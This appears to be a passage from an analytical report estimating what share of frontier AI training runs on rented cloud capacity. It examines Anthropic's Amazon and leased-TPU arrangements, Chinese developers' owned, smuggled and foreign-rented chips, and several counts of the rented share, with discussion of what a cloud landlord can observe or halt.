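Anthropic also rents nearly all of its compute, but it relies more than OpenAI does on sites that a cloud company built for it alone. At the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 40% of Anthropic's computing power. Amazon owns the campus, so a training run there counts as rented. In daily use, though, it works much like a private cluster, and it is debatable how much of a check Amazon's ownership provides.

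### A total that rests on a rival's memo

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it gave no figure for its capacity in gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The best public estimate is Epoch AI's, which puts Anthropic at 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI started from an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Because OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small, Epoch AI allows for a large error and uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

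Anthropic's fleet is a mixture of Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which makes the conversion to H100e harder than for OpenAI. A megawatt of Trainium2 chips supplies about 754 H100e, and a megawatt of the others about 977. Epoch AI guesses that Trainium2 took 52% of the power, so the average is roughly

0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 = 861 H100e per megawatt

Multiplying by 1,377 megawatts, the median estimate of Anthropic's power, gives the 1.19 million. The 90% interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from the memo. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the result only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million, while varying the power across Epoch AI's range moves it from about 0.85 million to 1.63 million.

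Anthropic's cloud spending suggests a lower total. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent. If its year-end capacity had been the same proportion of OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100e, less than the bottom of the interval. Epoch AI offers several possible explanations, including that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year and that Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent.

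Amazon's data centres provide a check that doesn't depend on OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle held 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, held about 200,000, and at least one industry analyst says Amazon built it for Anthropic too. If Anthropic used both sites and had only 730,000 H100e in total, 60,000 would be left for the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rented elsewhere. Epoch AI says Anthropic rented significant numbers of these chips, so the spending figure is probably too low and the memo may be about right.

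Unlike the estimate for OpenAI, this one also includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell Claude through their own services, because Anthropic pays for them. These chips make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total.

### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is Amazon's programme to supply Anthropic with data centres full of Trainium chips. New Carlisle, its largest known site, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, half the number Amazon said it had deployed by early 2026.

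The New Carlisle campus has kept growing. In early November 2026 Epoch AI estimated the capacity of its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts. That made the campus the largest AI data centre Epoch AI tracked until later that month, when Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2. Amazon's plans would take New Carlisle to 1,925 megawatts by 2028. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the present capacity could easily be between 740 and 1,450 megawatts.

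Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes the campus as dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models. Epoch AI presumes only that Anthropic is the sole or main user. Nobody has published how Anthropic divides the site between training and inference. The company told investors that it manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Some of that work probably took place at New Carlisle, but no public record ties a particular Claude model to the site.

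The campus resembles a private cluster because Anthropic chooses what runs there, shares it with few or no other customers, and is committed to Amazon for a decade. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the agreement. But Amazon owns the chips and would keep them if Anthropic left.

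### More landlords in 2026

Anthropic depended mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025. In April 2026 it added CoreWeave, in a deal reported at $6.8 billion, and in May it leased Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Its prospectus listed several more suppliers. The table below shows the largest compute deals, using the amounts Tom's Hardware found in the October filing. For Google, it instead uses the $121.3 billion minimum from the amended filing, up from $114.5 billion in the October version (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

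| Supplier | Chips | Commitment | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs, on equipment leases | About $161.2 billion | Five years per lease |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 |
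| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | 2034 |
| AMD | AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 |

By mid-November, Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These are for future capacity, and Anthropic will pay most of the money only as suppliers deliver it. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for Anthropic by the end of 2026. If those are right, New Carlisle now supplies about a fifth of Anthropic's power.

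### What Amazon can see and do

Amazon's most basic source of information is the electricity meter, which shows roughly how many machines are busy and when. A final training run can keep hundreds of thousands of chips busy for weeks, while the load from answering users tends to rise and fall over the day. But Anthropic can fill the quiet hours with experiments, which look much the same on a meter. Outsiders can estimate a site's size without the meter, so the main thing it adds is the timing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes making such estimates by measuring cooling equipment in satellite images and comparing the results with building permits.

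Amazon probably learns less from Anthropic's bills than from an ordinary customer's. A customer who rents chips by the hour pays for what it uses, so its invoices record its use. Anthropic has reserved a campus and owes a minimum however much it uses, so its invoices probably reflect how much capacity Amazon has made available. But Amazon can see from the contract how much compute Anthropic expects to need and when. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its cloud suppliers could learn about its business and compute needs in this way and use the knowledge to compete with it.

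Amazon presumably also controls who enters the buildings, and it could stop a run by cutting the power or the network. It would have a harder time finding out which model is being trained, because an engineer can't identify the model by looking at the racks. Amazon designs the Trainium chips, so it may be able to learn more from the machines than most landlords could. Anthropic has a good reason to prevent that, since Amazon sells its own models.

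It is much less clear that Amazon would want to stop a run. It has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, has an option to invest $20 billion more, and has agreed to lend up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds together brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Cutting off Anthropic would hurt Amazon's own investment and could leave it with a huge number of Trainium chips and no other customer large enough to take them. Amazon could also lose the $110 billion if Anthropic persuaded a court that the interruption was a serious breach. It would therefore need to be very sure before acting on a suspicion.

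Google has similar interests. It can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. But neither company is simply a partner. Amazon's stake can't exceed 12% and carries no votes or board seat. Anthropic also fears that its suppliers will put their own need for compute first. A landlord that competes with its tenant could be tempted to report it too readily, which is a different problem from overlooking misconduct.

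Even a landlord that would never act on its own initiative is a separate company that a government can inspect and order to act. If Anthropic trained on its own machines in its own building, only its own staff would hold the records and be able to switch the machines off. At New Carlisle, Amazon has its own meter readings, delivery records and maintenance logs, which Anthropic couldn't falsify without Amazon's help. Amazon would also be less exposed to a breach of contract claim if it acted under a legal order than if it acted on its own suspicions. If it broke the law to protect one customer, it would risk penalties across a very large business.

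This reply works well for Amazon, but less well for a company that exists to serve a single tenant and may not survive losing it. SB Energy, for example, told investors that it depends heavily on OpenAI. The reply also relies on the owner running the machines or at least being able to disconnect them, which is less certain under Anthropic's newest arrangements.

### The chips Anthropic was going to buy

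In 2025 Anthropic looked likely to become an owner of computing capacity. Banker's *Anthropic ще инвестира 50 млрд. долара в нови AI центрове в САЩ* (2025) reported that in November Anthropic had announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in Texas, New York and elsewhere with the cloud company Fluidstack. The plan was its first large infrastructure project without Amazon or Google. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

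Anthropic ended up leasing the TPUs from a company set up to buy them with about $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. A second deal, worth $63 billion, followed in October 2026. Several banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance another new company to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment, and Anthropic will lease them from 2027.

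UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes Broadcom's guarantee in the second deal. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $50 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay 0.725 × 50 − 20 = $16.25 billion. Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes to cover rent, at 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. Broadcom therefore has a large stake in Anthropic's success, though it neither owns nor runs the chips.

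Forlini puts the total rent at $125.2 billion and Tom's Hardware puts it at $161.2 billion. Both figures come from the prospectus and exclude interest. The difference is $36 billion, and in June Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* put the first lease package at about $36 billion. Perhaps only the larger figure includes that package, though the match could be a coincidence.

If leases like these cover the $21 billion of TPUs that Anthropic had ordered, a financing company will own the chips and Anthropic will decide what they run, so they won't lower the rented share of the world's compute as a purchase would.

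Under a new approach it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips directly and places them in dedicated buildings that other companies run for it. The first opened in 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Other companies also own the buildings, although headlines have called such sites Anthropic's own data centres. In August, for example, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a venture that will develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic. Funds run by Macquarie, an Australian investment manager, will own the venture with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic has also signed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky, due in 2027 and 2028.

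There is no sign that Anthropic does frontier training on chips it owns. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. If all of that went to computing hardware at Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, it would buy about 16 megawatts, or just under 20,000 H100e of Nvidia's GB200s. That is about the size of the Oracle cluster on which a run like Grok 4's would have taken more than three years. Spending from other periods could add to this, but hardly enough to matter next to more than a million rented H100e. The agreement with AMD is for hardware supply and might eventually make Anthropic an owner, but the first chips won't arrive until 2027.

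Anthropic may already train on the leased TPUs, since some were in use by 2026 and it runs all its compute as one pool. If so, the financing company that owns the chips is poorly placed to oversee the training. It can repossess them after a default, but it probably knows nothing about what they are used for. The investors who own the building know little more. The company that operates the site is better placed, but it runs the site on Anthropic's behalf.

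### Counting dedicated capacity as in-house

For a rule that relies on cloud companies, New Carlisle should count as rented capacity, because Amazon, a separate company with other business to protect, owns the chips and can turn them off. It resembles in-house capacity in that Anthropic controls the work and no other customers share the machines. The leased TPUs in Anthropic Direct are harder to classify. They have the same legal form as New Carlisle, but the arrangement looks more like xAI's leased chips at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI assigns to xAI because xAI controls them.

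The choice greatly changes the rented share of the five leading developers' 6.14 million H100e at the end of 2025. In every row below, Colossus 2 counts as in-house, and the small amounts that Meta and xAI rented, or may have rented, count as rented.

| Capacity moved from rented to in-house | Rented, million H100e | Rented share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 50% |
| New Carlisle | 2.61 | 43% |
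| New Carlisle and the Mississippi site | 2.41 | 39% |
| All of Anthropic's and OpenAI's | 0.15 | 2.5% |

The last row is extreme but not absurd. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on contracts of several years, so if dedicated capacity means any chips that one tenant has reserved for a long time, it would include most of OpenAI's fleet as well as Anthropic's. Requiring a whole campus would include much less. Someone who doesn't state which definition they are using could honestly report almost any frontier share up to 50%.

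Reclassifying New Carlisle as not rented lowers the rented share of these developers' compute by almost eight percentage points, but the aggregate share by only three, because the campus was a much smaller part of the world's 16 million working H100e. The effect on a count of final training runs could be much larger, or zero. If Anthropic trained its next frontier model at New Carlisle, the run would not count as rented under the narrow definition. If it used TPUs in an ordinary Google data centre, the run would still count as rented. In both cases, the owner would be a large cloud company that had invested billions in Anthropic.

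## Chinese developers: chips at home and capacity rented abroad

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta each owned. That figure covers chips bought through official channels. Chinese developers can also train on smuggled chips or on machines that foreign companies own in other countries.

It is harder to find out where a Chinese model was trained than where an American one was. Anthropic had to list its main suppliers when it went public, while the evidence about most Chinese developers consists of press reports, accusations by American officials and, since November 2026, traces of hardware in the published models.

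### What the 5% leaves out

Epoch AI's count of Chinese-owned chips includes Huawei's Ascend chips, as well as Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies bought before American export controls began in 2022 or that later complied with them. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of compute during 2025, measured by rated speed. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Nvidia's B200 can move data to and from memory almost twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the 5% may overstate how much useful work Chinese-owned chips can do. However, Epoch AI later removed about a million H100e that it had double-counted in the world total, which raises the Chinese share by roughly a quarter of a percentage point.

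Smuggled chips make a bigger difference. The earlier range of 0.3 million to 1.6 million H100e comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), whose median estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025. The world total should already include these chips because Nvidia sold them. Counting them as Chinese raises the share from just over 5% to about 9% at the median, or to between about 7% and 13% across the range.

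The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with about 300,000 H100e of chips alleged in indictments and news reports to have left the legal supply chain. It discounts claims that may be false and scales up the rest, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, which gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the chips each one handles, which gives 700,000. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged 300,000. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, although Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites.

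Trade statistics suggest the same. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of these chips may also appear in the indictments.

Counting smuggled chips as Chinese barely changes the estimated rented share of the world's compute. Moving the 660,000 H100e from "Other" to the Chinese row of the earlier table lowers the low estimate by about one percentage point and hardly changes the high estimate.

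When Chinese developers rent capacity abroad, the share of AI compute in rented clouds doesn't change, because the chips already count as rented out by their foreign owners. But every 200,000 H100e they rent abroad adds one percentage point to the share of the world's compute they use, without changing the share they own. There is no good public total for these rentals. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Reuters journalists discovered Shenzhen University's use of restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud only by reading Chinese procurement documents.

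### DeepSeek: its own cluster

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its own research before the export controls. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the V3 model was trained on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. The widely quoted cost of under $6 million comes from multiplying those hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The rental price was only an accounting convention, and V3 is usually counted as trained on DeepSeek's own machines.

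The record is less clear for later models. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from shipping to China. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, but declined to say how the government knew. Two months earlier, the news site The Information had reported that DeepSeek was using 2,000 to 2,300 smuggled Blackwells. Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) says DeepSeek denied using Blackwells, but gives no source for the denial.

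If the official was right, the run was in-house, with no cloud company involved. Smuggling would matter a great deal for export controls, but the cluster would still count as owned rather than rented.

DeepSeek also seems to be building larger sites of its own. ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that it plans a one-gigawatt campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with a plan to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in the region. Epoch AI's projections for a Huawei site imply that each chip is worth about half an H100e and needs about 1.8 kilowatts, so 160,000 of them would supply about 80,000 H100e and draw less than 300 megawatts, under a third of the planned campus's capacity.

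### Traces of the chips in the models themselves

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published the first technical evidence that Chinese developers use Blackwell chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examines the weights that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group have released. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and software sets them to random-looking values before training starts.

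A GPU generates those values in parallel, and the number of its processing units determines where each value ends up. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example from the study, in which one worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if there are 48 workers, or 1, 41 and 81 if there are 40. Training leaves a few weights almost untouched, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training text. DePue searched for combinations of a starting number and a hardware layout that would reproduce the surviving values.

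He then tested the matches on real chips. An H100 reproduced the values in DeepSeek's V3, which fits DeepSeek's account that it trained the model on H800s, a chip of the same generation. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in the newer V4-Flash, and neither chip reproduced the other model's rows. He also ruled out AMD chips for V4-Flash, because they round some numbers differently. For the other models, an oddly configured AMD chip remains a possible but unlikely explanation.

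The evidence is good for the type of chip but much weaker for the training run. A developer could create the starting values on one machine and train the model on others, and the weights don't record who owned the machines or where they were. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he doesn't name them. By mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026).

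DePue also estimates that training V4-Flash would have taken 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells running for six to eight weeks at 35% of their rated speed. If each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the total is 3×10^24 to 6×10^24 FLOP. Even his upper limit of 4,500 chips gives less than 2×10^25 FLOP over eight weeks. V4-Flash would therefore fall far below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which Grok 3 passed in early 2025. The estimate doesn't cover V4-Pro, a separate model.

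### Alibaba and ByteDance: training in South-East Asia

Alibaba, like Google, is a large cloud company that also develops its own AI models, the Qwen series. A Qwen training run on Alibaba's own chips would count as in-house, whether the chips were in China or in one of its foreign data centres.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips. It said that Chinese companies usually leased this capacity from foreign owners, and described DeepSeek as an exception that trained in China. The report is unconfirmed, but if it is correct, Alibaba did some of its largest runs on rented capacity, even though it also rents chips to others.

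Alibaba's newest model in DePue's survey carries traces of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell and includes the H100 and H800. Alibaba could have used Hopper chips that it bought legally or rented abroad.

The case that ByteDance uses foreign capacity is stronger, because it is known to rent from Oracle. But TikTok also needs a lot of compute outside China to recommend videos, so a rental contract doesn't prove that ByteDance trains its language models there. DePue's method doesn't work on ByteDance's main models, because the company keeps their weights private.

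### Moonshot and Zhipu

Moonshot AI, a much smaller company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claimed it could compete with leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Within days, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using similar servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (The Straits Times, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*). Moonshot had not publicly responded as of the next day (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

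The accusation covers both acquiring servers and using somebody else's. If Moonshot trained K3 on servers it had acquired, the run was in-house. If it used somebody else's servers in Thailand, the run was on rented capacity and the owner could have seen a large job. DePue found that K3's starting values match a GB200 or GB300, which fits either case.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Some experts doubt that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities, because so little time passed between the two releases. To the extent that distillation works, a developer can come close to the frontier with a smaller training run than its rivals needed, and that run would fall below a threshold set in FLOP.

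Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has used Huawei hardware for at least one model. Hugging Face (2026) checked developers' disclosures about the 4,000 most-downloaded open models it hosts, and Zhipu was the only notable laboratory it could find that reported training on Huawei's Ascend chips. But the newest Zhipu model in DePue's survey has traces of Nvidia's Hopper chips, so the company probably uses more than one kind of chip. Neither finding shows whether Zhipu owned or rented the chips.

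Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

### Horinger and the size of domestic sites

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the better-documented Chinese sites. When Epoch AI published a study of it on 6 November 2026, it had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 later that month, which lowered the ratio to about 5.5%.

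Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power, using Ascend 910B and 910C chips that Huawei owns. The first building came into use in June 2025 with 19,000 H100e, and two more opened in May and August 2026. Epoch AI expects the site to have 104,000 H100e by late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. Even the 2028 figure would be less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

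Huawei's chips also use more power and cost more for the same rated speed. Horinger supplies about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2 on Epoch AI's August figures. Epoch AI's capital cost estimates imply roughly $79,000 per H100e at Horinger and $32,000 at Colossus 2.

Horinger is still large enough for a frontier run. At the 25% utilisation assumed earlier, the whole site would complete 10^26 FLOP in 58 days and a run of Grok 4's estimated size in about nine and a half months. If Huawei's chips reached only 15%, the 10^26 FLOP run would take 96 days. The chips are in separate buildings, which might also slow a single job. It isn't clear which developers, if any, train there. A run by an outside developer would count as rented, but the owner able to monitor it would be Huawei rather than an American cloud company.

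### What an international count would have to include

The chips that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025 could together complete about 80 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, if every chip were working and reached 25% utilisation. If 7% of that capacity went to final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, it would be enough for five or six. In practice the chips are spread among many companies, and some are much better suited to training than others. Even so, 5% of the world's compute is enough for several developers to train near the frontier without smuggled chips or foreign clouds.

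| Developer | Where it reportedly trained | Owner of the chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V3 | China | DeepSeek or High-Flyer | DeepSeek named the chips; press reports give the location |
| DeepSeek, newer models | Inner Mongolia | Presumably DeepSeek | American official's claim; Blackwell traces |
| Alibaba | South-East Asia | Foreign companies | Unconfirmed press report |
| ByteDance | South-East Asia | Foreign companies | Unconfirmed press report; known rentals from Oracle |
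| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Thailand or its own servers | Unclear | American accusation; Blackwell traces |
| Zhipu | Unclear | Unclear | Disclosed use of Ascend chips; Hopper traces |

If the reports about Alibaba and ByteDance are right, two or three of the first four developers in the table trained on rented capacity, depending on whether Moonshot did. If the reports are wrong and all four used their own chips, the number is zero. Excluding Chinese developers from an international count would avoid this uncertainty, but the count would then miss the runs that foreign cloud providers are least likely to see.

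Even a correct list of locations might not be enough, because a developer can copy a half-trained model to another site and continue training there. A foreign cloud company might then see only the part of the run on its own machines, which could fall below a reporting threshold even if the whole run was far above it.

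## What share of frontier training is rented: four counts compared

Nobody has published the frontier share, the fraction of final training runs that developers carry out on rented capacity. Public data allow four counts that approximate it. Counting developers gives 40%, counting all their compute gives 48%, counting the largest known runs gives 33%, and counting the largest data centres gives 38% to 84%. Each figure depends on a few judgements about what to include, and some of these can change it by more than the gaps between the counts.

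### By developer

Of the five largest American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so the share is 40%.

The result depends on which companies are counted. Until SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major company working purely on AI that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent. xAI is no longer in the group because it now has a parent company, so the takeover alone raised the share that rents from 67% to 100%.

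The count also includes only five developers partly because Epoch AI (2026) covers only American companies, the industry its staff know better. It says the leading Chinese laboratories would qualify in principle. Adding DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot makes nine. Of these, five (56%) rent if all the reports of Chinese training on foreign machines are right, and two (22%) rent if none are.

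This count also gives SpaceXAI as much weight as OpenAI, which had nearly three times as much compute at the end of 2025.

### By compute

The next count weights each developer by Epoch AI's estimate of the compute it had for research, training and inference. The 2025 medians and 90% intervals are the ones Epoch AI published when it launched the dataset, and the 2024 medians come from its methodology page.

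| Developer | End of 2024, H100e | End of 2025, H100e | 90% interval for 2025 | Mostly rents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | No |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Yes |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | No |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | No |
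| Total | 1,464,000 | 6,127,000 | | |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 2,933,000 H100e, which is 48% of the total. Using the 635,000 H100e that Epoch AI's methodology page gives for SpaceXAI barely changes that share. Adding the small amounts that Meta and SpaceXAI may have rented raises it to 50%.

The share would be 30% if OpenAI and Anthropic were at the bottom of their intervals and the other three were at the top, and 64% in the opposite case. Both cases are unlikely, because all five estimates would have to be at the ends of their intervals at once. Assuming the five errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a 90% interval of 39% to 57%. They probably aren't fully independent, because Google's and Meta's figures both depend on assumptions about how long new chips take to install, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

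All of these figures are based on total compute, most of which goes to experiments and to running finished models. The rented share of final training runs could be quite different. If OpenAI and Anthropic put 5% of their compute into final runs and the other three companies put in 10%, 31% of the compute in final runs would be rented. If the percentages were swapped, the rented share would be 65%. Nobody outside the companies knows these percentages for 2025.

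The 2024 column provides a test of the claim that frontier firms increasingly own their clusters. At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had 41% of the five developers' compute, so the rented share seems to have risen by seven points in a year. Their compute grew almost fivefold, while the other three developers' compute grew about 3.7-fold.

 

The rise is uncertain because Epoch AI changed how it estimated Anthropic's compute, using cloud spending in 2024 and electrical power in 2025. It estimated OpenAI's compute from power in both years. Using cloud spending for both companies in both years gives about 45% at the end of 2024 and 43% at the end of 2025. The data therefore don't show that developers moved towards either renting or owning.

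The share may well have risen since. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute in 2026, as Epoch AI expected, and the other three triple theirs, the share will reach 55% by the end of the year.

### By known training runs

Only three models have a public estimate above 10^26 FLOP. Two of them are on Epoch AI's list of 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which ends around the middle of 2025. The third, Grok 4, came out later.

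| Model | Developer | Estimated FLOP | Place of training | Owner of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5×10^26 | Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6×10^26 | Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5×10^26 | | Cloud companies |

One run in three (33%) used rented capacity. Weighted by FLOP, the rented share is 14%, because the two Grok runs were much larger.

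Neither figure is firm. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true value was probably between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOP. If it was below 10^26, the rented share is zero. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could raise the share. Epoch AI inferred a figure of 6.4×10^25 FLOP from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is too low by that factor, the true value is 1.4×10^26 FLOP, and two of the four runs would be rented.

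Grok 3 and Grok 4 may also count as one run, as noted earlier. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning (further training that rewards a model for reaching certain goals) for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Counting the two together leaves one xAI run and one Anthropic run, so the rented share is 50%, or 67% if GPT-4.5 is included.

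Even the size of Grok 4's training run is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours, based largely on statements from xAI that Epoch describes as often vague. That is 51 days on 200,000 chips, less than half the 117 days implied by the 25% utilisation assumed earlier. Either xAI's utilisation was much higher than 25%, or it did part of the work in 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast.

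Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP gives a longer list. The table below adds Grok 4 to Epoch AI's 33 models. Numbers in brackets are training compute in units of 10^25 FLOP, and models without a number have no published estimate. Blank cells are unknown. The owners shown for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are inferred from how each company gets its compute, because the list doesn't include where each model was trained.

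| Developer | Models | Place of training | Owner of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 (50), Grok 3 (46) | Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI |
| xAI | Grok 2 (3.0) | | Oracle |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (15), Sonnet 4 (5.0), 3.5 Sonnet (3.6), 3.7 Sonnet (3.4), 3 Opus (1.6) | | Cloud companies |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (6.4), GPT-4o (3.8), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2), GPT-4 (2.1), GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Sora | | Cloud companies |
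| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0), 1.5 Pro (1.6), 2.0 Pro, 2.5 Pro, Veo 2, Veo 3 | | Google |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2), Llama 3.1 405B (3.8) | | Meta |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus (3.6), GLM-4 (1.2) | | |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 (2.1), Mistral Large (1.1) | | |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 (1.0), Inflection-2.5 (1.0) | | |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro (2.5) | | |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B (1.8) | | |
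| Huawei | Pangu Ultra (1.1) | | |
| Aramco | Metabrain (1.1) | | |

Of these 34 models, 14 were trained on rented capacity, 10 were trained in-house, and 10 were trained on capacity whose owner is unknown. The rented share is 58% of the runs with a known owner. Depending on the 10 unknown cases, it could be from 41% to 71% of all 34.

Sixteen of the models have both a known hardware owner and a compute estimate, and 10 of them were trained on rented capacity. Weighted by FLOP, the rented share of these 16 is 29%, because Grok 3 and Grok 4, which were trained on owned hardware, account for about three-fifths of the total.

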